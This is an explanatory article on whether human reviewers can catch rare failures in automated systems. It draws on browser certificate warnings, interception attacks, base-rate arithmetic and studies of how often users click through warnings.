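# Whether human reviewers can catch rare failures in automated systems, and what browser certificate warnings show

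## How certificate warnings work and what they ask of people

Human oversight of an automated system means that a person monitors what the system does, evaluates its decisions and can step in before they take effect. Organisations rely on it to catch mistakes when software helps decide who gets a loan, a job interview, a welfare payment or a diagnosis. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees privacy in the EU's own institutions, argues in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that just including a human is unlikely to prevent wrongful or harmful outcomes. It lists the belief that operators will inevitably detect anomalies among the false expectations about such systems.

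The doubt about human reviewers matters most when the system is nearly always right. If 9,999 decisions in 10,000 are fine, can the reviewer stop the one that isn't? Failures are so rare that finding out takes a very large number of cases. Web browsers provide that many, but most workplaces with a human review step don't.

A certificate warning is the page a browser shows when it cannot confirm a website's identity. The user can turn back or, in most cases, continue anyway. That makes the user a reviewer in the broad sense of someone who must accept or stop what an automated system has done or proposes. Browsers show hundreds of millions of these warnings every month, and almost none involve an attack.

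### What the browser checks

Encryption keeps outsiders from reading what passes between a browser and a website, but it does not protect the user if a thief controls the machine at the other end. So before loading a page over a secure connection, the browser uses a certificate to check whose machine it has reached. A certificate is a small file that ties a site's name to a cryptographic key.

Acer, Stark and colleagues (2017), in *Where the Wild Warnings Are*, describe the sequence. At some earlier point the site's operator obtained a certificate from a certificate authority, an organisation that signs certificates for applicants who can show that they control the name in question. When a browser connects, the site's server sends this certificate. The browser then runs its checks, of which three matter most here:

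1. **The chain.** The device holds a store of root certificates from authorities that its software trusts. The browser tries to build an unbroken line of signatures from the site's certificate up to one of these roots, usually through one or more intermediate certificates, which the server is supposed to send along.
2. **The name.** The certificate must list the exact name the user asked for, or a wildcard that covers it. The matching is literal. A certificate for *.example.com covers shop.example.com but not eu.shop.example.com, because the asterisk stands for one label only.
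3. **The dates.** Every certificate has a first and a last day of validity, and the browser compares them with the clock on the user's own device.

If any of the checks fails, the browser shows the warning and loads none of the page.

All three checks examine a site's certificates, so they can't show what anyone intends. A pass means that a trusted authority once vouched for whoever holds the key, and a failure means that there is a problem with the certificates.

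### What an interception attack looks like from the browser

In an interception or "man-in-the-middle" attack, someone who controls part of the network between the user and the site impersonates the site. Acer and colleagues name governments, internet providers, roommates and criminals on public networks among those who have done this. The attacker can copy the site's public certificate but does not have the matching secret key, and so has to present a different certificate. Trusted authorities should not sign a certificate in the site's name for someone who does not control the site. If the attacker cannot get a signature, the certificate's chain does not lead to a trusted authority and the browser shows a warning. A user who continues past the warning gets an encrypted connection to the attacker, who can read and alter whatever passes through.

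This happened on 24 April 2018 to users of MyEtherWallet, a website for holding the cryptocurrency Ether. For about two hours, attackers diverted traffic meant for Amazon's name servers, which translate site names into network addresses (Cloudflare, *BGP leaks and crypto currencies*, 2018). They sent back false addresses that led visitors to an imposter site. Its certificate carried the correct name, but the attackers had signed it themselves, so over a secure connection the theft could work only if the user accepted the bad certificate. Several people apparently did, according to Virus Bulletin's *$150k in cryptocurrency stolen through combined BGP-DNS hijack* (2018), and the thieves took about $150,000. Users who were already logged in did not have to type a password, because their browsers sent the stored login details automatically once they accepted the certificate.

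If a small club signs its own certificate instead of applying for one, its visitors' browsers run the same checks, and the chain fails at the same place. The club is harmless, unlike the MyEtherWallet imposter, but nothing in the certificate shows this.

Even an expired-certificate warning can come from an attack. In October 2023 the administrator of jabber.ru, a Russian chat service, saw a "Certificate has expired" message although every certificate on the server was up to date. *Encrypted traffic interception on Hetzner and Linode* (ValdikSS, 2023) traced the message to an interception. Someone had obtained valid certificates for the service's domain names, intercepted its users' connections for at least 90 days, and then let one of the certificates expire. ValdikSS suspects a German police order to the hosting companies but has no proof. The administrator could tell that something was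 wrong because the expired certificate was not on the server. An ordinary user had no way to check this and could reasonably have blamed a forgotten renewal.

### Why the decision goes to the user

Akhawe and Felt (2013) write in *Alice in Warningland* that browsers usually cannot distinguish a benign failure from a real attack, so they show a warning and let the user decide. When a browser can be certain of an attack, it shows an error page that the user cannot bypass.

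The IETF, the body responsible for most internet standards, has been wary of this arrangement. In 2023 it published rules for what software should do when a certificate does not match the site's name. An automated program should end the connection and log the error. A program that a person controls directly should tell the person and then end the connection. It may offer "advanced users" a way to proceed, but only with "extreme caution", for example by making them look through the whole chain of certificates first.

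A smaller edit, to the standard that governs how browsers and websites exchange pages, changed the user's role. Its editors had written that software should notify the user of an invalid certificate. They changed this to obtaining confirmation from the user, as Roy Fielding recorded on the working group's mailing list. This made the user the last safeguard, rather than someone who is only told about the problem.

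Browsers have let ordinary users, not just advanced ones, override certificate warnings. Akhawe and Felt report that in 2013 anybody could get past Chrome's warning with one click and Firefox's with three.

Everyone agrees that people should turn back during a real attack, but Akhawe and Felt describe two opposed views on false alarms. The first is that the warning should still put people off, because losing visitors pushes site owners to fix their certificates. On this view, the ideal clickthrough rate (the share of warnings that people dismiss in order to continue) is 0%. The second is that the warning should give people enough information to recognise a false alarm and dismiss it, so the ideal rate is 100%. Akhawe and Felt aim for 0% for all warnings, provided that browsers also cut the number of false alarms. This condition matters because people would otherwise have to give up on a great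 many safe sites to reach 0%.

### Judging an alarm and noticing a silent failure

Unlike the MyEtherWallet victims, customers of KLAYswap, a South Korean cryptocurrency exchange, saw no warning when attackers targeted them four years later. Birge-Lee, Wang and colleagues describe the attack in *Attackers exploit fundamental flaw in the web’s security to steal $2 million*. KLAYswap's pages loaded code from the servers of another company, Kakao, and on 3 February 2022 the attackers diverted traffic meant for those servers. They first used the diversion to convince a certificate authority that they controlled Kakao's site name, and the authority signed a certificate for them. Every check in customers' browsers then passed. The attackers served altered code that redirected customers' transactions, and stole about $2 million.

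APNIC's *What can be learned from BGP hijacks targeting cryptocurrency services?* (2022) rightly treats both thefts as attacks on internet routing, but they presented users with different problems. A MyEtherWallet user had to judge a warning after the browser had picked out this one connection from thousands, stopped it and asked for a decision. A KLAYswap customer saw no warning, so better wording of certificate warnings could not have helped. The customer would have had to notice the failure unprompted, on a page that looked the same as it had the day before.

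Discussions of human oversight often confuse these two tasks. A manager who says that "a person checks the output" may mean that someone looks at the cases the system has flagged, or that someone is expected to spot the bad case among all those it has not flagged. The EDPS paper touches on this confusion when it lists as a flawed assumption the belief that automated systems will hand over control in unusual situations. Often they do not, because a system may have no reliable way to recognize a situation it cannot handle. One of the paper's examples is a fatal crash in 2016, in which a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck crossing the road against a bright sky, and so could not warn the driver about it.

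Psychologists study the second task as vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something that seldom happens. Automation was supposed to relieve people of it. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter from the National Academies Press, cites Raja Parasuraman's observation that instruments may now do the detecting, but the same vigilance problems return whenever the instruments malfunction or something unusual happens. The evidence from certificate warnings is overwhelmingly about judging alarms, and results about one task should not be applied to the other.

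### Catches, misses and false alarms

Any check that sorts cases into bad and good has four possible outcomes.

| | Flagged or stopped | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| **Real failure or attack** | Catch | Miss |
| **Harmless case** | False alarm | Correct pass |

The scheme comes from signal detection theory, the study of how people and machines pick out signals from noise. *Fuzzy signal detection theory* (Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock, 2000) uses the traditional labels, in which a catch is a "hit" and a correct pass is a "correct rejection". The catch rate is the share of real failures that the check stops, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that set off an alarm.

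Certificate warnings involve two checks in a row, first by the browser and then by the user. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, analysed this arrangement using the examples of automated factories, airliner flight decks and power plant control rooms, where an automatic monitor alerts a human one. An attack is stopped only if both checks work. At MyEtherWallet, the browser warned users, but some continued anyway. At KLAYswap, the browser missed the attack, so customers had no warning to act on. When a harmless site's certificate has expired, the browser raises a false alarm, and a user who continues corrects the error. Clicking through a warning can therefore correct a false alarm or let an attack through, and a count of clicks does not distinguish between the two.

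Three quantities determine how often each outcome occurs. The base rate, which the reviewer can't control, is the share of all cases that are real failures or attacks. Sensitivity is how well the reviewer can tell real failures from harmless cases. It depends on the reviewer's skill and on whether the evidence on the screen differs between the two. The threshold is how much evidence the reviewer requires before calling a case a failure.

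A redesigned certificate warning may persuade more people to turn back without making them better at telling attacks from harmless errors. In signal detection theory, this is a change in threshold but not in sensitivity. Suppose one user turns back at every warning and another clicks through them all. The first catches every attack the browser warns about, but also loses access to every safe site with a badly maintained certificate. The second can visit all those sites but catches no attacks. Their catch rates are as far apart as possible, yet neither user can tell an attack from a harmless error. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the same theory to people who look for inaccurate or unfair outputs from AI.

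### What makes certificate warnings good evidence, and where they fall short

Browser warnings are attractive to study because there is so much data on them. Akhawe and Felt recorded 25.4 million warnings in May and June 2013, including malware and phishing warnings as well as certificate warnings. Acer and colleagues worked with 361 million certificate error reports from one year, all from Chrome users who had volunteered to send them. The standard version of Chrome sent only one report in five.

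The decisions were also real, which is hard to arrange in a laboratory. Akhawe and Felt cite a 2007 experiment by Schechter and colleagues in which 57 people met a certificate warning while logging in to a bank. Overall, 53% clicked through, but only 36% did among those using their own passwords rather than playing a role with invented ones. People behave differently when their own money is at risk, as it generally is in the field. Browser makers can also show different users different versions of a warning during ordinary browsing. Each report that Acer and colleagues collected recorded which experimental features were switched on and whether the user had continued to the site.

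Researchers cannot calculate a catch rate from the field data, because attacks are too rare and an attacker who controls the network can block the report from leaving the user's machine. Acer and colleagues say that the absence of attacks from their data does not mean there were none. Almost all of the millions of recorded decisions are therefore about false alarms, and researchers have to infer from them how people would have treated a real attack.

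Browser users also have no training in judging certificate warnings, so the results may not carry over to other reviewers. Nobody has taught them what a certificate authority is or tested whether they can tell a self-signed certificate from an expired one. A radiologist or a fraud analyst at least knows what a bad case looks like.

The warning also interrupts another task, such as paying a bill or looking up a train, and a user who heeds it has to abandon or delay that task, whereas a fraud analyst who stops a bad payment is doing their job. Users who turn back seldom find out whether an attacker was intercepting the connection.

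## Why almost all certificate warnings are false alarms

A user who sees a certificate warning needs to know how likely it is that someone is intercepting the connection. This is the warning's predictive value, the share of warnings caused by real interception. It can differ from the accuracy of the browser's checks by a factor of thousands, though people easily confuse the two.

### How rare failures swamp an accurate detector

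Axelsson introduces the problem with a medical test in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). The test gives the right answer for 99% of people who have a disease and for 99% of people who don't. One person in 10,000 has the disease, so a patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

Suppose a million people take a test for a disease that 100 of them have. The test comes back positive for 99 of those 100, but also for 1% of the 999,900 healthy people, or 9,999. So only 99 of the 10,098 positive results are right, about 1%. This surprises most people because they focus on the test's accuracy and forget how few people have the disease, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

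The same reasoning works for any detector. Call its catch rate H, its false alarm rate F and the base rate p. Among N cases there are Np real failures, and the detector raises an alarm for HNp of them. The other N(1 − p) cases are harmless, and they produce FN(1 − p) false alarms. Dividing the real alarms by all alarms removes N:

predictive value = Hp / (Hp + F(1 − p))

If failures are rare, p is close to 0 and 1 − p is close to 1, so the false alarm rate applies to nearly every case and the catch rate, H, applies to very few. Even raising H to 100% can't make up for this, because harmless cases still outnumber failures by thousands to one.

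### One attack in a million connections

To apply the formula to certificate warnings, we need F, the false alarm rate, for browsers. The best published figure comes from *Here's My Cert, So Trust Me, Maybe?* (Akhawe, Amann and colleagues, 2013). From February to November 2012, the researchers recorded the certificates that websites sent to about 300,000 users of ten research, university and government networks, then ran them through the checking code that Firefox used. Of 3.9 billion connections, 1.54% failed in a way that would bring up a warning the user could override. The researchers assumed that none of these failures was an attack, so their estimate of F is 1.54%.

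They had no measurement of p, so they supposed for illustration that an attacker intercepts one connection in a million. Suppose too that the browser catches every attack, so that H is 1. A million connections then produce one real warning and about 15,400 false ones:

0.000001 / (0.000001 + 0.0154 × 0.999999) ≈ 1/15,401

An attack is about 65 times as likely after a warning as before it, since 1 / 0.0154 is about 65. But that raises the chance only from one in a million to about 65 in a million.

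Better checks would raise fewer false alarms. The table shows how much this would help if attackers still intercepted one connection in a million.

| False alarm rate | False warnings per million connections | Chance that a warning is real |
|---|---|---|
| 1.54% (the 2012 estimate) | 15,400 | 1 in 15,401 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 in 1,001 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 1 in 101 |
| 0.001% | 10 | 1 in 11 |
| 0.0001% (one in a million) | 1 | 1 in 2 |

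Half of all warnings are real only when Hp equals F(1 − p). If attacks are rare and the browser catches all of them, this means the false alarm rate, F, must be about as low as the attack rate, p. Even if browser makers eliminated 99% of false warnings, there would still be 154 false warnings for each real one.

All of this depends on an assumed attack rate, and the true rate is unknown. But the same formula can show how common attacks would have to be for a given share of warnings to be real. With a false alarm rate of 1.54%, attackers would have to intercept about one connection in 66 for half of warnings to be real, and about one in 6,400 for even 1% to be real. So even if the true attack rate were 100 times the assumed one, almost all warnings would still be false alarms.

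The 1.54% figure is also rough. It counts connections, and a single page may open many of them to fetch images and scripts, so it is not the share of page visits that end in a warning. Akhawe and colleagues also left out the 38% of connections in which the browser had not named the site it wanted. The users they studied may not be representative of users worldwide. Google has a much larger sample, but Acer and colleagues could not release the share of Chrome's browsing activity that warnings represent.

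The same arithmetic applies to the user's decision after the browser shows a warning. A user who judges warnings with 99% accuracy, whether or not there is an attack, would very probably stop the one attack among the example's 15,401 warnings, but would also turn back from about 154 safe sites. Fewer than 1% of the decisions to turn back would be right. That might be acceptable if the attack would empty a bank account and the safe sites didn't matter much. A low predictive value doesn't make an alarm worthless, but even an excellent reviewer will mostly be stopping harmless things. Ordinary users are far less accurate, since the warning page often looks the same whether or not there is an attack.

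### The same arithmetic in intrusion detection

Axelsson used the medical test to introduce his main subject, software that monitors a computer network for break-ins and alerts a security officer. He imagined a small site with a few dozen users, whose machines write 1,000,000 log records a day. Two intrusions happen each day and each leaves traces in ten records, so p is 20 in 1,000,000, or 0.00002.

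With a perfect catch rate and a false alarm rate of one in 100,000, about 66% of alarms are real. Cutting the catch rate to a more realistic 70% lowers that share only to about 58%. But raising the false alarm rate to one in 1,000 lowers it to about 2%, even with a perfect catch rate. At this site, even that seemingly very good false alarm rate produces around 100 false alarms a day, compared with two real ones, counting each group of ten records as one event.

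Axelsson concluded that an intrusion detector is limited more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognise intrusions. He therefore advised judging the false alarm rate against the number of intrusions expected, rather than the number of harmless events that might have set off an alarm. This is good advice for anyone buying a system that flags bad decisions for human review. A vendor's claim that its system wrongly flags only 0.1% of good decisions means little until the buyer knows how many bad decisions to expect.

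Several detectors in published tests had false alarm rates between ten and a thousand times higher than his requirement allowed. A few came close to meeting it, although he doubted how well those results would hold up outside the tests. He also believed that a security officer would soon learn to ignore a system whose alarms were mostly false, but he based this on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills, not on experiments with security officers.

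He also noticed that because intrusions are so rare, an unflagged record is nearly always harmless, even if the detector is bad. In his example, if the detector never caught anything, the officer would still be right about 99.998% of the time to assume that an unflagged record was harmless. The officer would therefore see almost no sign in daily work that the detector was broken.

*Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that the base-rate fallacy was still a problem in cybersecurity. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) treats the large number of false alerts as a structural problem that better detection rules alone won't solve. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues counted between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day at an American supercomputing centre and could link only 0.01% of them to successful attacks.

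### What sets off the false warnings

Each certificate warning has a cause that somebody might be able to fix, although the formula treats false alarms as random. In the 2012 data, Akhawe and colleagues attributed 70.5% of the failed connections to an unknown issuer, meaning the browser could not link the certificate to any authority it trusted. Another 3% involved self-signed certificates, 18.8% involved certificates with the wrong name, and 7.7% involved expired certificates.

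Browser makers can't just tone down the warning about unknown issuers, because an attacker without a trusted signature triggers the same warning. Other causes of false alarms look easier to fix. About half of the connections with a wrong name would have passed if the asterisk in a wildcard certificate could stand for more than one label in a site name. Expired certificates were mostly on rarely visited sites, and about a quarter of them drew visits only in the week after they expired, which suggests that the owners then renewed them. An expired certificate is cryptographically as strong as a valid one, but browsers should enforce the date because a site name can change hands, and a former owner should not be able to keep using an old certificate.

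These researchers collected their data at the point where each network connected to the wider internet, so they could not see problems on users' own devices. Acer and colleagues could, because their reports came from the browser. When volunteers ticked a box on the warning page, Chrome sent the site's name, the time on the device's clock, and both the certificate chain it had received and the one it had tried to build. Security experts read more than 2,000 reports by hand over several months and used what they learned to write rules that sorted the rest automatically. The main sample ran from April 2016 to March 2017.

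The rules had to separate errors caused by a badly run site from those caused somewhere between the site and the user. The researchers used Googlebot, the program that visits websites for Google's search engine, as a properly configured visitor on a properly configured network. If Googlebot had met the same error at the site within the past 30 days, they attributed the error to the server. If a certificate's dates looked wrong by the user's device but right by Google's clock, they attributed it to the device. To identify network problems, they searched the certificates for the names of known filtering products and public login systems.

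This gave a cause for 62.8% of the reports. Servers accounted for 31.2% of all reports, and devices and networks together for 31.6%. The causes varied greatly between operating systems:

| Cause, as a share of all reports | Windows | Mac | ChromeOS | Android |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server omitted intermediate certificates | 1.3% | 4.8% | 0.8% | 35.8% |
| Server's chain led to no trusted root | 6.1% | 5.5% | 3.5% | 6.0% |
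| Server's certificate had the wrong name | 11.7% | 11.6% | 7.6% | 9.8% |
| Server's certificate was out of date | 4.2% | 4.4% | 2.8% | 2.7% |
| Device's clock was wrong | 33.5% | 8.7% | 1.7% | 8.5% |
| Public network's login page | 0.9% | 5.5% | 4.6% | 2.1% |
| Device lacked a network filter's root certificate | 6.6% | 3.3% | 9.1% | 1.2% |

Acer and colleagues attribute more than half of errors to devices and networks. That estimate relies partly on 100 reports that their automatic rules could not explain, which they checked by hand. They blamed servers for 37, networks for 44 and devices for 7, and found no cause for 12. Applying those proportions to all the unexplained reports puts devices and networks at about 51% of the total and servers at about 45%. That majority is narrow and based on a small sample, although the researchers also had reason to think they were undercounting network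 problems. It is much clearer that website owners could not prevent every error even if they all ran perfect sites.

**Wrong clocks.** On Windows, a third of all reports came from devices with the wrong time. Nearly all the wrong clocks were slow. If a site starts using a certificate on the day it becomes valid, a computer whose clock is two days behind will reject it as not yet valid. In September 2016 Google replaced some of its own certificates at short notice, and these errors jumped on Windows. The researchers don't know why so many clocks are wrong, but they suggest failing batteries, malware, and people changing the date to cheat in games or get around software licences.

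**Missing intermediate certificates.** On Android, the largest cause was a server that failed to send the certificates linking its own to a trusted root. In 87.3% of these cases, the server had sent only its own certificate. Chrome on Windows, Mac and ChromeOS could download the missing certificates, but at the time Android could not. An Android phone would still accept the site if it had picked up the missing certificate on an earlier visit to another site, so two people could open the same site and only one would get a warning. Certificate chains still cause similar problems. *Inside Certificate Chains Beyond Public Issuers* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied certificates from issuers outside the browsers' trusted lists and found that unnecessary extra certificates made validation results inconsistent.

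**Networks and security software.** A hotel or airport network often redirects a new visitor to its login page. If the visitor was trying to open a secure site, the browser receives the login page's certificate, which has the wrong name on it, and shows a warning. Schools and companies also decrypt their users' traffic to inspect it, using certificates they generate themselves. The browser shows a warning unless the user's device has the organization's root certificate installed, and many devices don't.

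Antivirus programs do the same thing on the user's own machine. In September 2015, a bug in Avast, one such program, was causing an estimated 1.5 million warnings a week. Avast had used the computer's clock to date its root certificate, so if the clock was wrong and someone later corrected it, the certificate could turn out to have expired. Affected users then saw a warning on every secure site they visited.

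Calling these warnings false alarms takes some judgement. The browser correctly detects that something has replaced the site's certificate, but a school filter does this in much the same way as a criminal. Acer and colleagues write that whether such interception is benign depends on how much the user trusts the equipment's owner. According to Mozilla's *How to troubleshoot security error codes on secure websites*, an unknown-issuer error on many unrelated sites most often comes from security software scanning the connection or from malware listening in, and the error alone doesn't show which.

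**Government sites.** Acer and colleagues also listed the 100 sites whose server errors had produced the most reports. Governments ran 65 of them, and education, the next largest category, accounted for seven. Some governments sign certificates with their own root and expect citizens to install it, which many never do. The researchers chose to count the resulting warnings as server errors. Other government sites had certificates that carried the wrong name or had been revoked by the issuer. The researchers contacted three national governments, and the United States fixed several dozen sites in response. The researchers worried that such errors train people to click through warnings on pages where they pay their taxes. Government sites were among the largest sources of false alarms, even though users might reasonably expect warnings on important official sites to be more trustworthy.

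### Why the reports cannot give an attack rate

Counting the attacks in the 361 million reports would not reliably measure the attack rate, assumed to be one in a million, because an attacker on the network could block the reports. Chrome's encryption only stopped the attacker from reading them, and for most of the period Chrome did not retry failed uploads.

Hotel and airport networks typically block all traffic until the visitor logs in, including the report about the certificate warning that the login page has just caused. Acer and colleagues believe they missed many of these reports. Attackers could also block reports on purpose, so the researchers studied only unintentional errors and did not try to find attacks.

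The 2012 network data can't supply the number either. Akhawe and colleagues assumed the data contained no attacks, so they would have counted any attack beyond the network's edge as a false warning in the 1.54%. An attacker inside the network, between the user and the monitoring equipment, could have gone undetected, because the equipment would have recorded only the attacker's own normal connection to the site.

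Huang, Rice and colleagues used a more direct method in *Analyzing Forged SSL Certificates in the Wild*. Between November 2012 and March 2013, they placed a small program on a sample of Facebook pages. It opened a second connection to Facebook from the user's browser and sent back a copy of the certificate it received. Of 3,447,719 certificates, 6,845 (about one in 500) were not Facebook's. Most of these came from antivirus software and the filters of companies and other organisations, but some came from malware.

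Even if every one of those forged certificates had been part of an attack and had triggered a warning, there would still have been about eight false warnings for each real one at a false alarm rate of 1.54%. The actual share of warnings that were real must have been far lower, because most of the interceptions were benign and a device with the right root certificate installed would have shown no warning. But this evidence covers only one website over a few months, and Huang and colleagues concede that an attacker who knew about their program could have blocked it or altered its reports.

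They also suspected that real attackers concentrate on particular places or on a few valuable targets, which a broad survey would easily miss. If so, no single attack rate applies to everyone. One in a million might be a fair average for the whole web but useless to someone whose traffic an attacker has singled out. During the two hours of the MyEtherWallet theft, the certificate warning was real for every visitor the attackers had diverted to their imposter site, and those visitors could not have known that the usual odds no longer applied to them.

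## What people do when a warning appears

The visitors whom the MyEtherWallet attackers diverted saw a warning of a real attack, but it looked like the false alarms. Researchers can't commit real thefts to measure how many people would turn back at such a warning, so the early studies staged attacks in laboratories. Browser makers later counted what people did at home and at work.

### Staged attacks in the laboratory

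In *The Emperor's New Security Indicators*, Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues (2007) asked 67 customers of one bank to log in to its website and look up details such as the date of their last statement. Each participant worked alone on a laptop in a Harvard classroom. Software on the laptop altered the bank's pages as they arrived, so that each of the last three logins showed a more alarming sign of an attack than the one before. The connection to the bank stayed secure throughout.

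At the first of these logins, the software removed the padlock and the "https" that show a connection is encrypted. At the next, it also removed the picture that each customer had chosen in advance, which the bank displays to help customers recognise its real site. A maintenance notice appeared instead, with "maintenance" misspelt. At the last login, a certificate warning copied from a test version of Internet Explorer 7 replaced the password page.

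Twenty-eight participants used their own accounts. The other 39 played a doctor with an invented account, and 20 of them also read that the doctor wanted to protect the password. The table shows how many people entered a password anyway. The totals shrink because the researchers excluded anyone whose response they could not confirm.

| Sign of an attack | Using their own account | Playing a role |
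|---|---|---|
| Padlock and "https" missing | 27 of 27 | 36 of 36 |
| Chosen picture missing | 23 of 25 | 35 of 35 |
| Certificate warning | 8 of 22 (36%) | 22 of 35 (63%) |

Only the certificate warning stopped many people. The earlier signs may have contributed by making participants suspicious before they reached it. Everyone saw the signs in the same order, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

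To compare the groups, Schechter and colleagues scored participants by how many signs of danger they ignored before refusing to log in. People using their own accounts behaved more safely than the role-players (p = 0.037). This result is fragile, because the difference was not significant when the researchers left out the role-players who had read about the doctor's concern for security (p = 0.184). That reminder had no visible benefit. Of the 17 role-players who read it, 12 went past the warning, compared with 10 of the 18 who didn't, a difference that could easily be chance.

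The 36% is also imprecise because it comes from only 22 people, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 20% to 57%. The researchers had excluded three more people from this group, who said they had entered their passwords although the software had recorded nothing. If all three had turned back, the rate would be 32%.

It is hard to say whether the laboratory made people more or less careful. Participants may have felt safe in a university classroom, and the $25 fee may have made them feel obliged to finish. But they also knew that someone was observing them, few had ever seen this kind of warning page, and none had a bill to pay before a deadline. Three people refused to sign the consent form, citing privacy and security, so the study may have lost some of the most cautious customers before it began. Of those who took part, 91% were students.

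In 2009 Sunshine and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, gave 100 people information to look up on their bank's website and on a university library's. Participants saw a certificate warning from one of three browsers or one of two redesigned warnings that the researchers had made. A user who weighed the risk would be more careful at the bank than at the library. Akhawe and Felt collected the clickthrough rates for the three browsers' own warnings, along with those from a replication by Sotirakopoulos and colleagues at the University of British Columbia:

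| Browser | Bank, 2009 study | Library, 2009 study | Bank, replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox 2 | 90% | 95% | not tested |
| Firefox 3 (3.5 in the replication) | 55% | 60% | 80% |
| Internet Explorer 7 | 90% | 100% | 72% |

People were hardly more careful with the bank. Only about 20 participants saw each warning, so a difference of five percentage points is about one person. An online survey by the same team gave a different picture, with fewer than half of 409 respondents saying they would continue to the site.

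In 2009, Firefox 3's warning stopped far more people than Internet Explorer 7's, but in the replication it stopped slightly fewer. This may be partly because the new participants used whichever browser they preferred, so the two groups could have differed in other ways. The researchers also recruited a more representative sample.

In the exit survey, 46% of participants said they had clicked through because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to complete the task. LERSSE's *The Lab Study Troubles* (2011), the group's own summary, describes a strong disparity between what participants did and what they said they would do on their everyday computers. Sotirakopoulos and colleagues concluded that the laboratory setting had inflated their clickthrough rates, and probably those of the 2009 study, whose method they had copied.

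The participants are probably right that the study setting led them to take more risks, but their explanations are weak evidence by themselves. Someone who has just ignored a security warning in front of a researcher has a motive to blame the setting. The Harvard experiment is better evidence because it compared what people did, and it also found that people with less at stake took more risks.

### Counting clicks in ordinary browsing

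Akhawe and Felt studied warnings outside the laboratory using telemetry, the usage statistics that browsers send to their makers if users agree. Their data covered 25.4 million warnings from 2013, including 16.7 million certificate warnings in Chrome. About 4.5 million copies of Chrome showed these certificate warnings, an average of nearly four each in about a month.

They also counted two kinds of warning that don't involve certificates. Both browsers checked addresses against a list, kept by Google, of sites that spread malicious software ("malware") or that imitate other sites to steal passwords ("phishing"). These were the clickthrough rates:

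| Type of warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most users turned back at five of the six warnings. Security experts had commonly assumed that people ignore such pages, and laboratory results had encouraged that assumption. In the laboratory, people had clicked through a Firefox certificate warning with almost the same layout at rates between 55% and 80%. Firefox's developers changed the wording after those experiments, so the laboratory setting may not explain the whole difference.

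The Firefox certificate figure rests on far fewer warnings than the others: 10,976, all from people testing versions of the browser that Mozilla had not yet released to everyone. The researchers had found that their original count for Firefox included warnings inside frames, small windows embedded in a larger page, where users might never notice them. That count gave a clickthrough rate of only 4.3%, but some of the users it treated as turning back may not have seen the warning. The corrected count covers warnings that filled the whole tab, but only the test versions had the correction.

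People who agree to share usage data may also differ from those who don't. Akhawe and Felt suspected that volunteers worry less about privacy and click through warnings more readily. If so, the click-through rates for all users would be lower than the measured rates.

All these rates are out of date, because they describe the warning pages that Chrome and Firefox showed in mid-2013, when Google was already testing replacements. The comparisons between kinds of warning and between kinds of user are still useful.

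**Differences by error.** Chrome's warning began with a short explanation of what was wrong with the certificate, and the clickthrough rate depended on the problem:

| Problem with the certificate | Share of Chrome's certificate warnings | Clickthrough rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown issuer | 56.0% | 81.8% |
| Wrong name | 25.0% | 62.8% |
| Expired | 17.6% | 57.4% |

Akhawe and Felt take the gap of 24.4 percentage points between unknown issuers and expired certificates as a sign that at least some users pay attention. They considered whether unknown issuers might be more common on unimportant sites, where people would click through any warning, but argued that Firefox should then show the same pattern. Firefox named the error only in a second box, which users reached after two clicks. About 80% to 88% of people who reached that box confirmed, with little difference between the main errors.

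That comparison is weaker than it sounds, because anyone who had opened the second box had already taken most of the steps needed to dismiss the warning. The researchers offer another explanation, which seems plausible: an expired certificate surprises people because the site worked last week, whereas a site with an unknown issuer produces the warning on every visit.

Paying attention to the warnings did not help users pick out attacks. Chrome users dismissed the unknown-issuer error, which the MyEtherWallet attackers triggered, more often than any other. They were most cautious about expired certificates, which usually mean that someone forgot to renew them.

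Few people looked for more evidence before deciding. Users pressed Chrome's "Help me understand" button on 1.6% of certificate warnings. Nobody in the Firefox sample opened the "Technical Details" on the main warning, and 3% of those who reached the second box looked at the certificate. But some people hesitated there, and users cancelled 14.6% of the times the box opened.

The telemetry did not record anyone's training or occupation, so Akhawe and Felt treated users of the Linux operating system and people who ran early test versions of a browser as likely to be technically skilled. These groups often took more risks. In the standard version of Firefox, Linux users clicked through 34.8% of phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% for Windows users. Linux gives no extra protection against a fake login page, so they were not relying on a safer machine. People running Chrome's most experimental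 version dismissed 54.8% of malware warnings, compared with 23.2% for the standard version.

The pattern is less clear for certificate warnings. Users of the most experimental versions clicked through somewhat more often in both browsers. Linux users also clicked through more often in Firefox, at 58.7%, but that figure comes from only 58 warnings. In Chrome, they clicked through less often than Windows users, at 64.2% against 71.1%. The researchers suggest that skilled people may be more confident, more curious about blocked sites or more irritated by warnings, but they did not measure skill directly or question any users. The data cast doubt on the idea that technical people are automatically safer reviewers, but they do not show that knowledge makes people careless.

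### Why Chrome's rate was twice Firefox's

Akhawe and Felt examined five possible causes of the 37-point gap between the two certificate warnings. Some are unrelated to how persuasive the page was, so the gap may not be due to better design at Mozilla.

The number of clicks may explain some of the difference between the browsers, since Firefox required three to continue past a certificate warning and Chrome required one. But for malware and phishing warnings, Chrome required two clicks and Firefox one, and Chrome users still dismissed those warnings more often. Also, 84% of the people who made the first two clicks in Firefox made the third. The researchers suggest that people make one decision and then click as often as they must. However, they had no data on how many people gave up between the first click and the second, so the need for a second click may have deterred some people.

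Firefox's page also looked more forbidding, with a picture of a policeman and the word "untrusted" in its title. This probably helped, but the researchers doubted it was the main cause, because the two browsers' malware and phishing pages also looked different and users' responses to them differed much less.

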